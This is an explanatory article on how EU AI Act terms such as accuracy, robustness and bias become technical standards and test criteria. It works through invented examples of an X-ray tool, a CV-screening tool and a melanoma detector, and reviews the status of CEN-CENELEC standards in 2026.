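# How "reliable", "robust" and "unbiased" AI become technical standards: cases from medicine and hiring

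## From a requirement to a test: the steps in between

Technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are agreed documents on how to build, run or test AI systems. Laws and ethical guidelines now call for AI to be accurate, robust, reliable and free of unfair bias, but a word like "accurate" does not define a test. For a program that reads X-rays or ranks job applicants, someone has to decide what the word means, how to measure it, which data to use, and what score is high enough. Standards committees and companies make most of these decisions. Medicine and hiring are useful to compare because a doctor can often find out later whether a patient was ill, while an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done.

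### What a standard is and who writes one

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a network of national standards bodies with one member per country. Its counterpart for electrical technology is the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. According to ISO's *Consumers and Standards*, consensus does not require a unanimous vote, only that no important interest group maintains its opposition on a substantial issue. ISO and IEC write AI standards together through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. The corresponding European bodies are CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, dates from 2021. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

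Some standards specify a result. A standard for clinical thermometers, for example, might require readings within 0.2 °C of the true temperature, which anyone with a good reference thermometer could check. Other standards specify a process. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, lists thirty-eight controls for organisations that make or use AI, and *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that it governs an organisation's processes rather than any specific system. A company can earn a certificate for following it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the certificate attests to a documented, audited way of handling AI risks, not to the safety, lawfulness or fairness of any particular system. A hospital that buys from a certified company therefore cannot tell from the certificate how many tumours the product misses.

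Test methods are a step between a requirement and a test. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (2025) covers how to measure robustness in neural networks, the type of program behind most current AI. The system's maker still chooses the level of robustness to reach and has to justify the choice in writing.

### How EU law divides the work

In EU product law, legislators set essential requirements, which state the result to be achieved, such as a high level of safety, but not the technical detail. The European Commission asks standards bodies to supply that detail, a division of work that EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, calls the "New Approach" in *European standards*. A European standard adopted at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), if the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission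 must publish a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Products that follow the standard then have a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume they meet those requirements. The European Commission says that the burden of proving otherwise falls on the authorities.

A maker may ignore the standard and prove compliance by another technical route, as the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guidance confirms. The presumption also applies only to the requirements that the standard aims to cover, and KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, a German guide for users of standards, warns that even a standard with an Official Journal reference may omit necessary aspects. The legal benefit is still large, because a company that follows a harmonised standard on accuracy has little need to argue about what accuracy means. In practice, the standard's definition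 comes close to being the legal one.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, follows this plan. It sets essential requirements for high-risk systems, including hiring tools, and its Article 15 deals with accuracy and robustness. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the current dates as December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and August 2028 for those inside regulated products. Digital Policy Alert records that the harmonised standard EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026, after its reference appeared in the Official Journal. It was the first harmonised standard published for the Act, and it is a process standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management system of a provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, as opposed to a deployer, which uses it.

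### The steps in order

Getting from a legal word to a test that a system can fail takes six steps.

1. **The word.** A law or guideline asks for a quality, such as accuracy.
2. **The property.** Someone says what the word means for this system in this use.
3. **The metric.** A formula turns the system's answers into a number.
4. **The test data and the reference standard.** Testers choose the cases to run, and the diagnosis or label that they will treat as the truth for each case.
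5. **The pass mark.** Someone fixes the level that the number must reach.
6. **The evidence.** The provider keeps records that let an outsider check the earlier choices.

The ISO/IEC draft follows much the same order for robustness. The provider first sets out the objectives, the metrics and the perturbations (specified changes to the input) that the system should withstand, then fixes and justifies the pass marks, and only then runs the test. The order matters because a provider who has already seen the result can set the mark just below it. However, the draft lets a provider who sets no mark at the start set one during development, in light of a baseline measurement.

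Standards writers cannot complete all six steps for every AI system. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says it may be impossible to prescribe accuracy metrics and pass marks for every high-risk system. It recommends that standards instead guide providers in choosing them. The company whose product is being tested must therefore do much of the work of turning the requirement into a test.

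### An X-ray tool, from word to property

A hypothetical tool checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. It scores each image from 0 to 100 and flags those above 50 so that a radiologist reads them first.

*Accuracy*, in the legal sense, is how well the tool does this task. *Robustness* is how well it maintains that performance when inputs or conditions change, such as when images come from a portable machine at the bedside. *Reliability* is consistent performance over time, across places and with repeated use. In ISO/IEC 25059, an international quality model for AI, robustness is one part of reliability. *Bias* has two common meanings. In statistics, it is error that tends in one direction and so does not average out. In law and ordinary speech, it is an unfair disadvantage to some group, and people disagree about which differences are unfair. A tool that misses more collapsed lungs in women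 than in men has a systematic error, and most people would also call it unfair.

A tool can easily have one of these qualities without the others. It might do very well on the hospital's fixed machine and badly on the portable one, which makes it accurate but not robust. A broken tool that never flags anything is perfectly consistent but useless, since it gives the same answer on every machine, in every hospital and for both sexes. The ISO/IEC draft therefore describes robustness as building on an existing level of performance, so a robustness figure means little without an accuracy figure.

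### The metric

Suppose the provider runs the tool on 1,000 images, 100 of which show a collapsed lung. All the numbers are invented.

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the image | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Tool does not flag it | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the tool finds (90 out of 100, or 90%). *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly does not flag (810 out of 900, or 90%). *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct (90 out of 180, or 50%). *Statistical accuracy* is the share of all its answers that are correct (900 out of 1,000, or 90%). The broken tool that never flags anything would also have 90% accuracy, since 900 of the images show no collapsed lung.

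Precision depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 10 images in 1,000 showed a collapsed lung, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, for a precision of about 8%. A provider can truthfully report either 90% or 8% for the same tool.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the tool scores a random true case above a random non-case, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the tool answered only yes or no, its AUROC could be calculated from the table. The chance that it flags the true case and not the non-case is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance that it gives both the same answer is 0.18, which counts as half, so the AUROC would be 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The tool's actual scores could rank those tied pairs correctly or incorrectly, so its true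 AUROC could be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.99.

### The test data, the pass mark and the records

If the provider takes all 1,000 images from one hospital that has only fixed machines, portable ones go untested. The ISO/IEC draft calls for test data that represent the domain of use and, as far as practical, are independent of the training data. Each image also needs a reference standard. A CT scan, which shows the lung in cross-section, is a strong one, but doctors order it for only some patients. Alternatively, two radiologists can read every image and agree on a diagnosis. The test then measures the tool's agreement with the radiologists, so any mistake it shares with them counts as correct.

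Now suppose the provider has set a pass mark of 95% sensitivity. The tool fails because its sensitivity is 90%. The provider then lowers the score at which the tool flags an image from 50 to 35. The tool now finds 96 of the 100 collapsed lungs, so it passes. It also raises 180 false alarms, up from 90, so specificity drops to 80%, precision to 35% and statistical accuracy to about 82%. The AUROC does not change, because the tool's scores for the images are the same.

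The figure that went from 50 to 35 is the *decision threshold*, which determines whether the tool gives a positive result for each image. The pass mark is the standard the tool as a whole must meet to be accepted. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the JRC brief and the ISO/IEC draft both call the pass mark a "threshold". If the pass mark covers only sensitivity, a provider can help the tool meet it by lowering the decision threshold, so a sensible rule also sets a minimum for specificity. A pass mark on AUROC avoids that problem but doesn't show how the tool will perform at the decision threshold the hospital uses.

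The 95% minimum for sensitivity can't be calculated from the test data. Someone has to set it by weighing the harm of missing a collapsed lung against the time radiologists waste on false alarms. Someone also has to decide how to account for chance. With only 100 true cases, a measured sensitivity of 96% is consistent with a true value from about 90% to 98%, so the rule should state whether the measured figure or the bottom of that range must reach 95%.

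The records should then show which version of the software the provider tested, at what decision threshold and on which images, and who supplied the diagnoses. They should also show the date the provider set the pass mark.

### A hiring tool through the same steps

A hypothetical hiring tool scores the CVs of call-centre applicants and passes the best to a recruiter. The requirement is again that the tool be "accurate", which seems to mean that it should pick people who will do the job well. A good call-centre worker could be one who handles many calls, one whose customers are satisfied, or one who stays for more than a year, and these may not be the same people. The employer decides to define good workers as those whom a supervisor rates "good" after six months.

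The employer tests the tool on the old CVs of 400 past hires, of whom supervisors rated 240, or 60%, good. The tool shortlists 200 of them, and 150 of those were rated good, so its precision is 75%. The employer had set a pass mark of 70%, reasoning that the tool should clearly beat past hiring, so the tool passes.

Sensitivity is harder to measure. Among the people the company hired, the tool found 150 of the 240 good workers, or 63%. Nobody rated the applicants whom recruiters turned away, so the test cannot show how many good workers the tool would miss among them. The X-ray provider could fill a similar gap by ordering more scans, but the employer would have to hire people it does not want.

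The reference standard, supervisors' ratings, is also weaker. If supervisors tend to underrate older workers, a tool that does the same will score as more accurate than one that doesn't. The records should therefore include everything the X-ray provider keeps, plus the reasons for trusting the ratings.

### A precise number for the wrong thing

The employer could repeat the test on ten thousand workers, reduce the statistical uncertainty to almost nothing, and still not know whether the tool picks people who do the job well. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought social scientists' vocabulary for this problem to the study of computer systems. A *construct* is something nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need for care. Researchers have to make assumptions to infer it from what they can observe. *Construct validity* is the degree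 to which the resulting numbers measure the construct.

Jacobs and Wallach start with height, treating a measurement as the true height plus an error. If a ruler's errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so collecting more data will not remove the error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on the use of language models as judges, treats the first kind of error, random error, as a matter of reliability and the second, systematic error, as a matter of validity.

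A measure can fail on either count. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Clifford's teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so repeating the measurement was enough to show that the score lacked *test-retest reliability*, the tendency to give similar results when the thing being measured has not changed.

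In their medical case, US health programmes that offer extra help to patients with complex conditions used models to find those with the greatest needs. Many of the models measured need by the cost of a patient's care, which also depends on access to care. Black patients had very different past costs from white patients with comparable needs. Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Such a model could predict costs perfectly every year and still direct help to the wrong people, so repetition would not have exposed the fault.

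The same doubts apply to the call-centre ratings. They may leave out part of the job or reflect something else, such as a supervisor's liking for people of a similar background. Comparing them with another measure helps only if that measure is sound. Jacobs and Wallach point out that agreement between two measures with the same flaw is falsely reassuring. For example, last year's ratings from the same supervisors would agree closely with the current ones but could share their flaws.

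They also insist that construct validity is a matter of degree and that critical reasoning, not a checklist, has to support it. This fits awkwardly with a pass mark, which produces a yes or a no. A standard can make comparing 75% with 70% mechanical, but whether supervisors' ratings were the right thing to count is still open to argument. The most a standard can do is require the provider to make that argument in writing. This is roughly what the JRC brief means when it says that providers' chosen metrics and pass marks should be "demonstrably appropriate" to the aims of the law.

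## The European Union's unfinished standards for accuracy and robustness

Article 15 of the AI Act has five paragraphs, and none of them contains a number.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Under Article 8, providers should take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art. The Act does not specify how large a drop in performance makes a system inconsistent, or how often anyone has to check for one. Suppose the invented X-ray tool found 90 of 100 collapsed lungs before release and finds 86 of another 100 a year later. The difference could easily be due to chance, and even if it is real, someone has to decide whether a drop of four percentage points matters.

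Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with measurement institutes and others to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. It puts no duty on providers.

Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The provider chooses the metrics, so for the X-ray tool it could declare the 90% sensitivity and specificity and leave out the much lower precision. Article 13 limits this choice a little by requiring the instructions to also describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups. The instructions go to the hospital or employer, and Article 15 gives patients and job applicants no right to see them.

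Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Taken literally, that phrase sets no limit, because a provider could always add another backup. The paragraph mentions backups and fail-safe plans as possible solutions. A fail-safe for the X-ray tool might send any image it cannot process to a radiologist, marked as unchecked, so that nobody assumes the tool found nothing wrong.

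The same paragraph covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. Providers must remove the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, or reduce it "as far as possible". A hiring tool that learns from an employer's recent hires, for example, learns partly from its own shortlists. If it initially underrates older applicants, the employer will hire few of them, and the tool's new training data will contain few examples of older workers who did well. A provider who retrains the tool every year and sells the result as a new version could create the same loop, but the paragraph's wording arguably does not cover that case.

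Paragraph 5 requires systems to resist attackers, such as people who tamper with training data or craft inputs to cause mistakes. It lists kinds of attack but specifies no test that a system must pass.

### Who checks an X-ray tool, and who checks a hiring tool

Diagnostic software becomes high-risk through medical device law. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside check. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and the IVDR, which covers tests on samples such as blood, both require this check for most AI software; makers may certify only some simple devices themselves. A *notified body*, a certification organisation designated by a national authority, carries out the check and, under Article 43 of the AI Act, examines the Article 15 requirements in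 the same assessment.

The Act treats recruitment tools as high-risk because Annex III, its list of AI uses that can seriously affect people's lives, includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The provider assesses its own system, without a notified body, and signs a declaration that it complies. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) points out that the same arrangement applies to most listed systems in credit, education and welfare. A provider can also declare that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption, so a tool that scores CVs would have trouble qualifying.

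Before the X-ray tool goes on the market, its provider has to persuade a notified body that 95% sensitivity is appropriate. The hiring provider can decide for itself that 70% precision is appropriate, although national authorities can investigate its tool once it is on the market. The notified body is independent and has some medical expertise, but like the providers, it has no official pass mark to apply.

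### What the Commission asked for

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. In June 2025 the Commission replaced that request with C(2025) 3871, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. CEN and CENELEC also missed the new deadline, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updates.

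Section 2.6 of the request defines accuracy as the capability of an AI system "to perform the task for which it has been designed". The Commission warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. Under this definition, accuracy depends heavily on how the provider describes the task. If the provider of the call-centre tool says that the task is to predict supervisors' ratings, the tool can count as accurate whether or not those ratings identify good workers.

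The standards must contain specifications "ensuring an appropriate level of accuracy", a phrase the committee has been given straight from Article 15. They must also require providers "to select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their metrics and levels, in light of the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission therefore expects providers to choose their own metrics and levels, under a standard that makes them choose carefully.

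Robustness gets much less detail. Section 2.7 tells the committee to cover everything in Article 15(4), but it does not define robustness, mention metrics or say what a provider should declare.

For both accuracy and robustness, the standards must include, "where applicable", testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for assessing compliance. An objectively verifiable criterion need not set a minimum level of performance. Any two inspectors could agree on whether "the provider set the pass mark before the test and recorded the reasons", but a poor tool could meet that criterion. A criterion such as "sensitivity is at least 95% on images from three hospitals" is just as verifiable and would be much harder to meet. The request allows either kind. Under the request, the committee must also work from the state of the art, by which the Commission means accepted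 good practice and not the latest experimental research.

The committee may write "vertical specifications", meaning rules for a particular sector. For accuracy, the request requires the standards, where justified, to establish metrics and tools specific to certain AI systems, to measure accuracy against "suitably defined levels". A numerical accuracy level for systems that read chest X-rays could enter EU law this way. Where the committee does not go into such detail, it must at least offer a range of technical options for providers to assess against the purpose of their own system.

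There are reasons not to set figures for each sector. A sensitivity that is adequate for a tool that sorts a radiologist's queue could be far too low for one that sends patients home unseen, and a committee would need a great many figures to cover every use. Hiring poses a more basic problem because employers don't agree on what counts as a good worker. Without any sector figures, though, two providers of near-identical X-ray tools could set very different pass marks and both follow the standard.

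### The accuracy standard goes back to the start

Papers from 2025 and early 2026 call the accuracy and robustness standard prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). That number now belongs to a standard on transparency.

In February 2026 the old plan was still in place. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces to widen participation in standards work, described a standard in two parts. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. The working group had gone through the last objections to Part 2 at the end of January and was about to send its final version to the Commission before the *enquiry*, when national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft.

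By July the plan had changed. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on accuracy or robustness. Both topics returned as new projects on 4 August 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry on the German standards body's website, gives that start date for Part 4, on accuracy, and DIN gives the same date for Part 5, on robustness. A DIN entry for Part 2 has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but describes a standard on transparency.

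DIN gives no reason for the split and no planned publication date for either new part. The Commission's request may explain the split, since it lists logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness as separate items, in that order, and the five parts now match them one for one. Each harmonised standard must also state exactly which legal requirements it covers, which is easier when a document has one subject. Separate documents can also be finished at different times, so a disagreement about accuracy no longer has to delay the rules on logging.

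The committee keeps its working drafts confidential, and the public description of Part 4 is two sentences long. According to the *AI trustworthiness framework* from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports standards experts, Part 4 will provide "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" on accuracy, and it "is not specific to any particular sector". In an older description of Part 2 at DIN, from a project begun in May 2025, the standard was to include a method for adapting the general requirements to specific domains or applications. The new description doesn't mention one. If the finished text matches the new description, hospitals and call centres will share one accuracy standard, and any accuracy figure for chest X-rays will have to come from another source.

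Standards on measurement may supply part of what is missing. The committee is drafting prEN 18281, on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems, which could apply to an X-ray tool. Another draft, ISO/IEC 23282, covers language systems, such as a program that reads CVs. ETUC describes it as guidance on how to select, implement and interpret evaluation methods, with requirements on how to apply the metrics. Both standards would help a provider measure accuracy, but not decide what score is high enough.

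Of the three qualities in Article 15, cybersecurity is closest to having a standard. According to its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* is due to be published on 12 January 2027 and will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a protective measure achieves its aim.

| Standard | Subject | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
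| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft, open for public comment since October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun in August 2026, no planned date |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun in August 2026, no planned date |

The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027. Parts 4 and 5 will almost certainly not be finished by then, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request, as it did in 2025.

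### A standard for the organisation, not the tool

The draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, failed its enquiry, which closed at the end of January 2026. Too few countries voted in favour, and they represented too small a share of the population. National bodies and others had sent in 1,288 comments, and the committee set aside five days in London in March to settle disputes over them. CEN and CENELEC published the standard by the end of July, and the Official Journal reference followed in October. During this period, an emergency measure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allowed a draft that passed its enquiry to skip the final vote.

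EN 18286 corresponds to Article 17 of the Act, which requires a provider to have a quality management system, including written procedures for testing and validating its AI systems. The provider must also write down how it will meet any of the Act's requirements that no harmonised standard covers, which currently include accuracy and robustness. A provider that follows EN 18286 therefore gets a presumption of conformity for how it organises its testing, but not for the results.

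The draft standard on risk management comes closer to setting a pass mark. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry version of prEN 18228, defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, reduce the risks they find, and then judge whether the remaining risks meet the criteria, both individually and overall. The draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", but it requires top management to have a policy for setting the criteria and includes an annex on the evidence that can support them.

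Suppose the X-ray provider decides to accept at most 5 missed collapsed lungs per 1,000 images. In the earlier test, 100 of the 1,000 images showed a collapsed lung, so the tool would have to find at least 95 of them, which gives a pass mark of 95% sensitivity. But in a hospital where only 10 images in 1,000 show one, the tool could miss half of them and still meet the criterion. The criterion is clear and any inspector could check it, but it counts misses per image when it should count them per patient with a collapsed lung.

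Such criteria are harder to write for hiring. The draft covers risks to fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and one annex deals with acceptable interference with those rights. An employer can estimate how often its tool rejects people, but cannot easily estimate how often those rejections are wrong.

### New dates, with or without standards

The duties for recruitment tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for medical devices a year later. Because the standards were not available, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to make the dates depend on them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties would have begun within six or twelve months of a formal Commission decision confirming that standards and other compliance tools were available.

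Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both rejected the idea and chose fixed dates. These are set out in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament voted on it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it was published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July. Recruitment tools and most other systems on the Annex III list have until 2 December 2027. Diagnostic software and other AI in regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

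Fixed dates let companies plan and prevent a deadlocked committee from postponing the law indefinitely. But the duties will then apply even if the accuracy standard is still missing. EN 18286 took about eight and a half months from the end of its enquiry to its publication in the Official Journal. At that pace, the enquiry on accuracy would have to close by late March 2027 for the standard to be available on the day the recruitment duties begin, and providers would still have no time to prepare. The committee might go faster, since it can draw on the near-final text of the old Part 2 and EN 18286 was held up by a failed vote. The equivalent deadline for medical devices is November 2027, which looks more achievable.

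If the standard is late, providers still have to meet Article 15, but they must make their own case that their level of accuracy is appropriate. Under Article 41, the Commission can write *common specifications* itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver a standard, and providers who follow these get the same presumption of conformity.

According to Cuatrecasas, a provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date may keep selling that model without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. A CV-screening tool on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain on the market without ever meeting Article 15. A significant change to its design would end the exemption, which gives the provider a reason to put off improvements.

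### Why medical devices stayed under the Act

During the negotiations over the new dates, device makers sought a full exemption from the AI Act's direct requirements. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, which includes medical devices. For products covered by Section B, the Commission instead writes the requirements into the product law, so makers follow a single set of rules. Parliament wanted to move all the Section A laws to Section B.

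In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe, the device industry's European trade association, argues that the MDR and IVDR already contain rigorous requirements for safety and performance, so a second layer "does not raise the bar". The association says the extra layer adds complexity and paperwork, and may make patients wait longer for new technology. This is a fair point about accuracy and reliability. The MDR already requires makers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use, and a notified body already asks for evidence of how well a diagnostic tool works. Until a standard defines "an appropriate level of accuracy", it is hard to see what that requirement adds.

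The opposing argument is that the AI Act and the MDR deal with different dangers. In its standardisation request, the European Commission says that the hazards covered by the AI Act "concern different aspects" from those in the product laws, and that its requirements should complement them. The MDR, which dates from 2017, has no specific rule about feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own outputs, or about whether training data represent the patients on whom a hospital will use a tool. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, which product safety laws do not usually cover. After a move to Section B, the AI requirements for devices would also have had no effect until someone rewrote them. The Commission has until August 2028 to do this for machinery, the one sector that did move.

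The Act's high-risk duties do not apply to any medical device until 2028, so both the delay to patients and the extra protection are still forecasts. The duplication may turn out smaller than the industry fears, because one notified body will check both sets of requirements in one assessment. The maker will still have to write documentation that satisfies both laws.

Parliament's proposal failed because the Council would not accept it. The negotiators' deal of 7 May 2026 kept medical devices in Section A. MedTech Europe attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany, and says that for medical devices the Council's position prevailed, so both laws apply in parallel. This account does not fully explain why the outcomes differed, since machinery makers could have faced the same objections about hazards and fundamental rights.

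Device makers did get a concession in the deal. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission may limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. Until it does, makers must satisfy both laws. A separate revision of the MDR and IVDR, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would go further by making device law the main framework and applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. If it passes, device law and its own standards could define "accurate" for diagnostic software, while recruitment tools would stay under Article 15 of the AI Act.

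## A skin cancer detector: four choices behind "accurate enough"

A program that detects melanoma, a potentially fatal skin cancer, counts as a medical device in the EU. From August 2028 its provider will have to show an "appropriate level" of accuracy under Article 15, but no standard yet defines that level. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes four choices the provider has to make: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and where to set the pass mark. The paper calls these choices "techno-normative" because each looks technical but involves a judgement about which errors are acceptable.

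In an invented example, 10,000 people have their moles checked and 20 of them have melanoma. A program that always answers "no melanoma" is right about 9,980 people, so its statistical accuracy is 99.8%, but it finds none of the melanomas. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds 18 of the 20. It also raises 998 false alarms, so its precision is about 1.8% and its statistical accuracy is only 90%. The useless program scores higher because of *class imbalance*, which also inflated the score of the broken X-ray tool. Healthy people so outnumber the sick that the score mostly reflects how the program classifies healthy people.

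### Choosing the metric

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues open with a real app whose makers claimed "99.8% accuracy". They point out that a program that always answers "no" could score about as well. The app's figure may not have been statistical accuracy. Edge Health's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, a consultancy's report for the English health service, gives the same 99.8% for a detector called DERM, but as a *negative predictive value*, the share of "no melanoma" answers that are right.

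Switching to negative predictive value helps less than one might hope, because it also depends on how common melanoma is. In the invented example, the always-no program scores 99.8% on this metric too, and the real detector scores 99.98%. Melanoma was more common among the lesions that Edge Health analysed (835 in 33,693), so an always-no program would score about 97.5% there. A buyer who doesn't know how common melanoma was in the test can't tell whether 99.8% is impressive.

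Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem by measuring the two kinds of error separately, but they don't show which error matters more. Suppose the provider lowers the decision threshold, and the detector now has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. It finds 19 melanomas and raises 1,996 false alarms. The AUROC can't show whether this is better, because lowering the threshold doesn't change the scores it is calculated from.

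One approach that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe is to multiply the penalty for one kind of error by a factor that reflects its relative importance. In the table below, the penalty is 1 point for a false alarm and 10, 100 or 2,000 points for a missed melanoma.

| | Always no | 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 95% sensitivity, 80% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed melanomas | 20 | 2 | 1 |
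| False alarms | 0 | 998 | 1,996 |
| Cost if a miss counts as 10 false alarms | **200** | 1,018 | 2,006 |
| Cost if a miss counts as 100 | 2,000 | **1,198** | 2,096 |
| Cost if a miss counts as 2,000 | 40,000 | 4,998 | **3,996** |

Each system has the lowest weighted error total in one row, although its performance is the same in every row. The always-no program has the lowest total when a missed melanoma counts for less than about 55 false alarms. The original detector is lowest between about 55 and 998, and the more sensitive setting is lowest above 998.

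Test data can show how often a missed melanoma spreads, how many false alarms lead to a biopsy, and how long the extra appointments delay other patients. It cannot determine how much weight each error should get. Someone still has to compare a death with several hundred anxious weeks and small scars. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) notes that a clinician and a patient may weigh these harms differently. A health service has a third point of view, because false alarms also lengthen the wait for people with painful conditions such as psoriasis. Dermatology had a backlog of 441,000 appointments in July 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from NICE, the body that advises the English health service on treatments.

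Some ethicists object to using a single factor because it assumes that a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service belong on one scale, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call a normative assumption in its own right. The objection is serious, but a provider still faces the trade-off if it declines to name a number. Choosing the original detector over the more sensitive setting leaves one more person with an undetected melanoma and spares 998 people a false alarm. Anyone who makes that choice on these grounds has implicitly judged one missed melanoma to be less bad than 998 false alarms.

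Regulators make such choices too. DermaSensor is a handheld device for checking suspicious skin lesions, used by US doctors who are not dermatologists. Innolitics' *DEN230008* (2024), a copy of the official decision summary, reports that during development the device correctly cleared only 28 of 136 harmless lesions that doctors had biopsied, a specificity of 20.6%. Regulators accepted this because sensitivity was high and the benefit of identifying skin cancer outweighed the risk of excess referrals. This reasoning treats a missed cancer as worse than an unnecessary referral, but doesn't specify how much worse.

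### Balancing metrics, and the weight inside the F-score

Developers often want one number to rank their models by, and a popular one is the *F1-score*, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures. In terms of counts, the formula is:

F1 = 2 × cancers found ÷ (2 × cancers found + false alarms + cancers missed)

The original detector has an F1 score of 36 ÷ 1,036, or 3.5%. The more sensitive setting scores 1.9% and the always-no program scores zero. Choosing by F1 therefore favors the original detector. This looks like a sensible compromise, but nobody has had to say how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed melanoma.

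Even so, F1 gives a missed melanoma exactly the same weight as a false alarm. It belongs to a family of scores with an adjustable setting, β (beta). *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) shows that these scores give a missed case β² times the weight of a false alarm, and in F1, β is 1.

If missed cancers and false alarms count equally, the always-no program should win, with 20 errors against 1,000. It loses because the F-score divides the number of errors by a quantity that grows with the number of people flagged, so each error counts for less when a program flags more people. This can produce a ranking that few doctors would choose if someone described it to them. A program that flagged all 10,000 people would make 9,980 errors and score 0.4%, ahead of the always-no program, which makes 20 errors and scores zero.

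A provider can raise β to favour sensitivity. The common F2-score sets β at 2, which weights a miss as heavily as four false alarms. That is far below the weights at which the ranking of these detectors reverses. The more sensitive setting would get the higher F-score only if β exceeded about 29, which weights a miss as heavily as roughly 850 false alarms. In the table, the switch comes at 998. The two figures differ because the F-score involves a division, so a provider who had settled on a weight couldn't simply use its square root as β. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues likewise object, in general terms, that the effect of β is non-linear and that an outsider would need far more resources to work out afterwards what values a given score encodes.

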